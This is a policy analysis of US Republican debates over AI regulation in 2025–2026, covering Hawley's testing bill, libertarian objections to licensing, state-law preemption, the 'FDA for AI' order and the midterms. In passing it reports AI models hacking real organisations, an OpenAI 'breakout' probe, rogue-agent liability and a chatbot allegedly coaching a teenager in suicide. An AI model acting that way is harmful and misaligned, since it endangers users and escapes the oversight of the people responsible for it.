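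The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still showed no further action the following June. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported their letter, as well as opposition from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump, who dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

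Hawley's bill also had competition from other proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from other Senate negotiators that would go further than Hawley's by letting the government stop a release, and would also override state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted only a "kill switch" that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold for *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that anything larger was impossible before the midterm elections and probably impossible in the weeks after them. Blumenthal was still asking senators to support the testing bill on 30 September. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so as of December 2026 its sponsors have only weeks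 left before they would have to start again.

### Hawley's reasons

Hawley talks mostly about children and work. He often tells the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and coached him in suicide. Hawley also cites evidence of a company's own choices, an internal Meta document that allowed "sensual" chatbot conversations with minors.

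He told Compact that the greatest risk was AI replacing workers, because people who lose their livelihood also lose the independence that citizens of a republic need. His figures on this are weaker. In his article, he cites a report that nearly one in five American workers expect AI or automation to replace them, which measures worry rather than actual job losses. In a 2025 speech, he relied on one chief executive's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years.

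His third reason is the power of a few companies. In that speech, summarised by his office in *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), he argued that AI was strengthening people who were already the most powerful in the world. By June 2026 he was telling Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", according to *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), also from his office.

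Hawley says less about catastrophic risk in these speeches, though it fills most of his main bill. When Compact asked about the technical and national security dangers, he deferred to people who knew more about them. The hacking incidents made this part of his case more prominent. The bill also attracted supporters with little interest in his politics, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a step toward preventing existential catastrophe.

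Many progressives share these worries, and Hawley differs from them more in his reasons than in his bills. He argues from Christianity that work is a calling, so a universal basic income would make the problem of unemployment worse by paying people to do nothing. He also blames the Progressives of a century ago for handing government to experts, and told Compact that regulators could never keep up with a complex society, a point he credited to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Progressives have usually trusted agencies more, and many of them favour algorithmic fairness rules that address discrimination, which is not central to Hawley's case. Some also want to go further than he does. Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) included the view that the OpenAI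 investigation was "only a start".

His distrust of experts is hard to reconcile with a bill that relies on classified tests by government specialists. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the specialists to report to Congress, which would decide on any permanent rules. But voters can't easily judge that decision when the evidence is secret.

### Other conservatives

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, joined the testing bill as a co-sponsor in March 2026, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Her own focus is protecting children and creators. She and Blumenthal sponsor the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms take reasonable care to protect minors. She also backs the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness. Tennessee, home to Nashville's music industry, already has a law against such imitations.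 Blackburn argued in 2025 that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. Someone with this view could accept preemption in return for a strong enough federal law.

The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and child-rearing, defends state AI laws because of its experience with social media. It had urged states to require age checks and parental consent for social media, and several did so while Congress was still debating. It opposed the moratorium on state AI laws partly because families might again wait years for Congress to act. The social media history is good evidence that states move faster, though it doesn't show that their laws work.

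Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives and a former Google employee, argues that a state may protect its own residents when Congress has not. His 2026 bill would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. Thierer would leave such rules on AI development to the federal government. Because a Republican proposed it, the bill also makes it harder to blame the patchwork of state AI laws on California and other Democratic states.

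### One release under two approaches

Suppose a company has trained a model above Hawley's threshold and plans to release it on 1 March. The model is good at finding flaws in hospital computer networks, and the company has not noticed.

Under Hawley's bill, the Energy Department could ask for the weights and code well before March, because a developer's duties may begin when it starts training. Testers would probably try to make the model attack a network, and if they succeeded, they would report the danger and recommend safeguards. The company could then fix the model, delay it, or release it on 1 March regardless. If it refused to hand over the weights and released the model, it would owe at least $30 million after thirty days on the market. If somebody used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue under the AI LEAD Act, and under the bill with Murphy the company could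 be liable for designing the model recklessly.

Chilson and Thierer would leave testing voluntary. Chilson would encourage the company to offer its model to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, but the company could release it without doing so. Thierer might accept a light federal duty to disclose some information about the model's risks. After an attack, the hospital could sue under ordinary tort law and prosecutors could charge the attacker. Officials would then ask whether existing law had left a gap and, if so, give an existing agency the power to fill it.

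Neither approach would necessarily stop the release. They differ on whether the government may require a review first and on how much new liability the developer should face. Chilson and Thierer have not published a reply to the testing bill, but their objections to licensing also apply to parts of it.

#### Delay and capture

Chilson and Thierer's complaint that audits go out of date would apply to any evaluation that takes months. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model has the same duties, so a start-up that adapts a large open model might also have to deal with the Energy Department. Hawley's best reply is that his bill has no waiting period and is mainly a way to collect evidence. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, wanted lawmakers to hold off while they learned more about AI. The testing bill is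 also meant to help officials learn, and they would probably learn more by examining models than by waiting. But Hawley's reply would be much stronger if the bill set a deadline for the tests.

Chilson and Thierer would expect regulatory capture, with the largest developers shaping the tests and absorbing the costs while smaller rivals struggled. The minimum fine is the same for every developer, so an amount that a giant could pay for weeks might ruin an open-source developer within days. Hawley thinks the companies have already captured the process without any agency. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the day before his September hearing, AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Companies that write their own promises don't need to capture a regulator. Chilson and Thierer can fairly answer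 that a company can break or abandon a bad promise much more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law, and that rivals don't have to sign it.

Jessica Melugin, a free-market technology analyst, took a similar position on Hawley's article. Morning Answer Chicago summarized her view in the title *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*.

#### Free speech

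Thierer's First Amendment objection is weaker against Hawley's bill than against a true licence, because the bill makes the right to release a model depend on handing over materials, not on what the model produces. The objection is strongest for open-source developers, who release models by publishing their code and weights.

Liability rules could also conflict with the First Amendment. Reason pointed out that it protects social media platforms from a duty of care over the speech their algorithms select, and that nobody yet knew how far this protection extends to AI companies. If it does extend to them, courts could strike down parts of the AI LEAD Act. Hawley replies that an AI agent is a product, and that whoever makes it recklessly should pay for the damage. His argument works well for an agent that crashes a hospital's computers, where the software's actions cause the harm, but less well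 for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since a company afraid of lawsuits might stop it from discussing suicide or medicine with adults who need to.

#### Lawsuits after the fact

Both sides want courts to deal with harm. Chilson and Thierer listed tort law among the existing remedies in 2022, and since 2023 Hawley has wanted to let people sue. At Hawley's hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations. Chilson and Thierer make a similar argument. But Ohm told the senators that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. He urged strict liability for developers, who would have to pay even if they had been careful.

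Whatever the standard of proof, a lawsuit can't make a company pay more than it owns. If an attack could do $500 billion of damage and the developer is worth $20 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer no financial reason to prevent the other $480 billion. Payment also can't bring back people killed in the attack. These limits are the best argument for examining the most capable models before release, but the argument applies to very few other AI products.

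The best reply is Chilson's warning that testing can create a false sense of security. He and Thierer can add that delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better model. These are good reasons not to rely on tests alone, but Hawley's bill would still allow lawsuits.

Thierer's own test for regulation also leaves him some room to agree. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes the test as saying that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". When he and Chilson wrote against licensing in 2023, the threat from frontier models was mostly a prediction. By September 2026, developers had admitted that their models had hacked real organisations. Thierer would have to explain why that is not concrete enough to justify compulsory testing of the few models most capable of hacking.

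## How much did RTP influence Republican AI policy?

RTP probably had little direct influence on Republican AI policy. Two of its contributors, Thierer and Chilson, argued for ideas that Republican leaders later took up, but they did most of that work at R Street and the Abundance Institute.

Evidence of influence would include a bill, executive order or committee report that cites an RTP paper, an RTP contributor who takes a government post and works on AI there, or an official who credits the project. An idea that appears at RTP first and in policy later is weaker evidence, because people often reach the same idea separately. The timing is stronger evidence when the idea is specific. Many Republicans would favour light regulation if RTP had never existed, but far fewer would think of barring states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

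### Citations and government posts

A brief web search found no AI bill, executive order or congressional report that cites RTP, and no official who credits it with a policy. This doesn't rule out influence, because congressional staff often borrow arguments without naming the source, and bills rarely cite podcasts.

The House hearing at which Chilson testified on 2 April 2025 shows how hard it is to prove that Republicans borrowed from RTP. Scott Fitzgerald, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired it, opened by criticising people who wanted to create "whole new agencies" for AI and decide which tools were "approved". He added that government intervention too early "locks in incumbents". Chilson and Thierer had made much the same case in 2023. But Chilson was representing Abundance at the hearing, and the documents listed in the official record include a statement from Cato's Huddleston and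 a letter from the Consumer Technology Association, but nothing from RTP. Fitzgerald could also have taken the argument from many other sources, since Republicans have used it about many industries.

The closest thing to a citation is Huddleston's mention of the 2023 essay in her comments to the Justice Department, but she was writing from outside government, and RTP did not publish the essay.

Some RTP contributors held senior government posts before they worked for the project. Paul Ray, who chaired its group on regulatory process, had earlier worked at the White House, according to his Federalist Society biography. From April 2007 to January 2009, Susan Dudley, a former chair of the same group, ran the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules, according to her National Academies biography. That was seven years before RTP began. Chilson was the Federal Trade Commission's chief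 technologist before he co-wrote the 2022 paper. These careers suggest that RTP was good at recruiting former officials, but they don't show that it sent its own people into government.

RTP could also reach people who work in Congress. In October 2022 it held an event with the Federalist Society's Capitol Hill Chapter, according to the listings around the Society's *Explainer Episode 42*. The event is not evidence, though, that anyone who attended acted on what they heard.

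Dean Ball's move from Mercatus to the White House is a clearer link between outside research and policy, because as an adviser he could present his ideas directly to officials. His only visible connection to RTP is one podcast episode.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

Thierer was calling for a "learning period" moratorium in his work for R Street in 2024, a year before the House voted for one. Lawmakers would hold off new AI rules for a fixed time while they found out which harms actually appeared. Congress had used similar pauses in 1998, when it temporarily stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access, and in 2004, when it limited federal safety rules for people who fly on private spacecraft. On 4 June 2024, Thierer submitted testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee as an R Street fellow, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth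 and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024).

The 2022 RTP paper warned of a patchwork of state laws without asking Congress to override them. RTP therefore helped publicise the problem that the moratorium was meant to solve, but the proposal for it came through R Street.

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included the ten-year moratorium, by 215 votes to 214. While the Senate considered the bill, Thierer testified in Congress again for the R Street Institute, telling the House Oversight Committee about the benefits of AI in government (*Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony*, 2025). In a round-up of his appearances, R Street complained of "many misperceptions" about the moratorium's scope. RTP released its podcast on the moratorium only after the House vote.

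Senate Republicans then tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, but then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Still, the think tanks had persuaded at most the House leadership, and Republican senators who worried about children or their own states' laws had enough votes to block the moratorium.

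Republican leaders were again trying to override state AI laws in November 2025 and were circulating new language, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The order also directed White House science advisers to recommend federal legislation that would override conflicting state laws. The legislative framework followed on 20 March 2026, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*.

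Despite these efforts, states were regulating AI more six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House also needed votes in Congress, so in June it offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and a federal rule on checking users' ages in return for preemption, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (2026). Blackburn already backed the two bills.

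Preemption remained a Republican goal, but the White House was now willing to accept new regulation in exchange. That trade makes it harder to credit RTP's authors with the policy, because Chilson and Thierer had listed child-safety bills among the unwelcome mandates of 2022. Free speech groups also objected to the White House's offer.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft, released the same month, also moved away from the original moratorium. It would preempt state laws for three years instead of ten (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) and impose federal duties on developers. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

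Thierer has a fair claim to have shaped this debate. A time-limited halt to AI regulation is a fairly distinctive idea, he was promoting it a year before the House vote, and he often appeared before the relevant committees. The timing doesn't prove that House staff took the idea from him, and they may have chosen the ten-year term themselves. But if they did take the idea from him, they could have done so without RTP.

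### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

There is a better case that opposition to licensing started partly at RTP, since Chilson and Thierer discussed the 2023 Senate hearing on its podcast before they wrote their essay. The Trump administration seemed to share their view at first. Vice President JD Vance made the capture argument in a speech in Paris in February 2025, warning that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

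In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials because of its potential use in cyberattacks. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told an interviewer that the White House was studying an order under which new models that might create vulnerabilities would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported his remarks in nearly identical wording. Sources differ on whether the interview was on Fox Business (Fortune) or Fox News (Mitchell).

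Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon softened the message. She posted that the administration would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" and would not pick winners and losers. Mitchell took this as a sign that an approval system was unlikely, but she reported that officials still disagreed about how strictly to vet new models.

Chilson's newsletter then published *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The article refers to the 2023 essay by its R Street title and does not mention RTP. It adds a longer argument about the harm caused by delay. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after Europe had it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites experts who think that delays to this drug and similar ones caused thousands of deaths a year. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years typically needed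 to develop and register a drug with the 10 to 15 months in which an AI model may be released and retired.

Those delays do real harm, and regulators have good reason to fear blame for a bad drug more than for a late one. But a fair account of the FDA would also include the people it protected. In the early 1960s it kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market while European doctors were prescribing it. Whether an AI approval system would prevent more deaths than it caused depends on how dangerous the models are, and we can't learn that from the history of beta blockers.

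The newsletter cannot have prompted Wiles's post, because it quotes the post. Chilson and Thierer may have reached the White House some other way, since both were criticising the idea publicly that month, but reports of the episode credit other people. Their argument was also already common among conservatives. On the day of Hassett's interview, Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance made a similar case in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner. He relied on a 2007 criticism of the FDA by two Hoover Institution scholars and cited neither RTP nor the 2023 essay.

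By 21 May the White House had an order ready to sign. Like the final version, it kept testing voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump postponed the signing that afternoon. Citing the Washington Post, Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Trump had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI "czar" until March. Sacks feared that voluntary reviews might later become mandatory.

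Those calls are the best-documented case of anyone changing the administration's AI policy that spring. They explain the postponement but not the decision against licensing, which was already in the draft. Officials had dropped licensing sometime in the fifteen days after Hassett's interview, if they had ever agreed on it. Wiles's post is the main public clue to that change. Görgen counts her among the officials who saw Mythos as a security emergency and wanted the order, so she did not oppose oversight in general.

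Trump signed the revised order, with its shorter preview period, less than two weeks later, Newsday (2026) reported. Sacks praised it and pointed to the clause against licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Washington lawyers and analysts disagreed about its significance. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI, while the full title of CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* said that "accelerationists" were still in charge. Both views are reasonable, because the order went further than anything Trump had signed before on AI oversight but much less far than Hassett had suggested. The order's text gave Chilson and Thierer the outcome they wanted, but the government's use of export controls against Anthropic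 ten days later made that outcome less secure.

### Other explanations

Presidential advisers and technology executives probably have more influence than any think tank, at least over executive orders. Sacks could call the president, and the order changed after he did. RTP had four staff members and took no positions.

Competition with China also mattered, or at least Trump publicly gave it as a reason. He said he had postponed the May order because he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". John Thune, the Senate majority leader, also talks about a race with China, but he draws a different conclusion and supports some federal rules. Fear of China may explain why Republicans want light regulation, but it does not settle whether Congress or the states should write it.

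The influence of campaign money is harder to assess. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million, of which the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each contributed $25 million over time, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its money may help explain why Republican leaders kept returning to preemption. It can't explain the House's moratorium, which the Senate removed before the network existed. Technology companies, however, were lobbying Congress long before that.

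The industry is also divided. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. According to Görgen, Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later.

The ideas that RTP's authors and Republican leaders had in common most plausibly reached those leaders through the think tanks' own advocacy. R Street and Abundance testified, signed letters to Congress and commented on drafts, none of which RTP could do because of its neutrality. Without RTP, Thierer and Chilson would have lost a publisher for one long paper and a regular place on a podcast, but kept their jobs, their access to committees and nearly all their arguments. Thierer published his book *Permissionless Innovation* with Mercatus in 2014, two years before the Federalist Society began assembling RTP's working groups.

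RTP may have influenced policy more slowly, in ways this kind of evidence would miss. The Federalist Society's members include judges, government lawyers and people who will later hold those jobs. A lawyer who heard the argument against AI licensing on a podcast in 2023 might use it years later without remembering where it came from. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the same lawyer could have read the argument in a newspaper.

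### After the midterms

Republicans entered the autumn of 2026 without an agreed policy. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune said the same day that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", and that he was working with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to reintroduce a bill. The bill would require developers to guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. Speaker Mike Johnson said "we may need to do something" but stressed corporate responsibility. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive.

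By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election dealt with the electricity costs of data centres. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called the measure "relatively toothless". The Senate blocked a version of it.

Democrats then won control of both chambers in November, and anger over data centres helped them in key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent a combined $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

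The election results are better evidence of voters' views on data centres than on AI regulation. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but those measures did not cover preemption or licensing. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races also lost, so Republicans who wanted stronger AI safeguards were not obviously more likely to win than those who didn't.

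In the week after the election, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass legislation before they lost their majority, including a national moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Roger Marshall of Kansas had already said he would support local moratoriums, and Jon Husted of Ohio wanted technology companies to pay for the power they use. Both positions fall short of a national moratorium, but they are closer to it than to the light regulation that Chilson and Thierer recommend.

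In early December the administration's voluntary testing programme and its order against state laws were still in place, and Congress had passed neither preemption nor a general law on frontier models. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. From January, Republicans who want to override state AI laws will need Democratic leaders to schedule the vote, and Trump can veto any bill he considers too strict.
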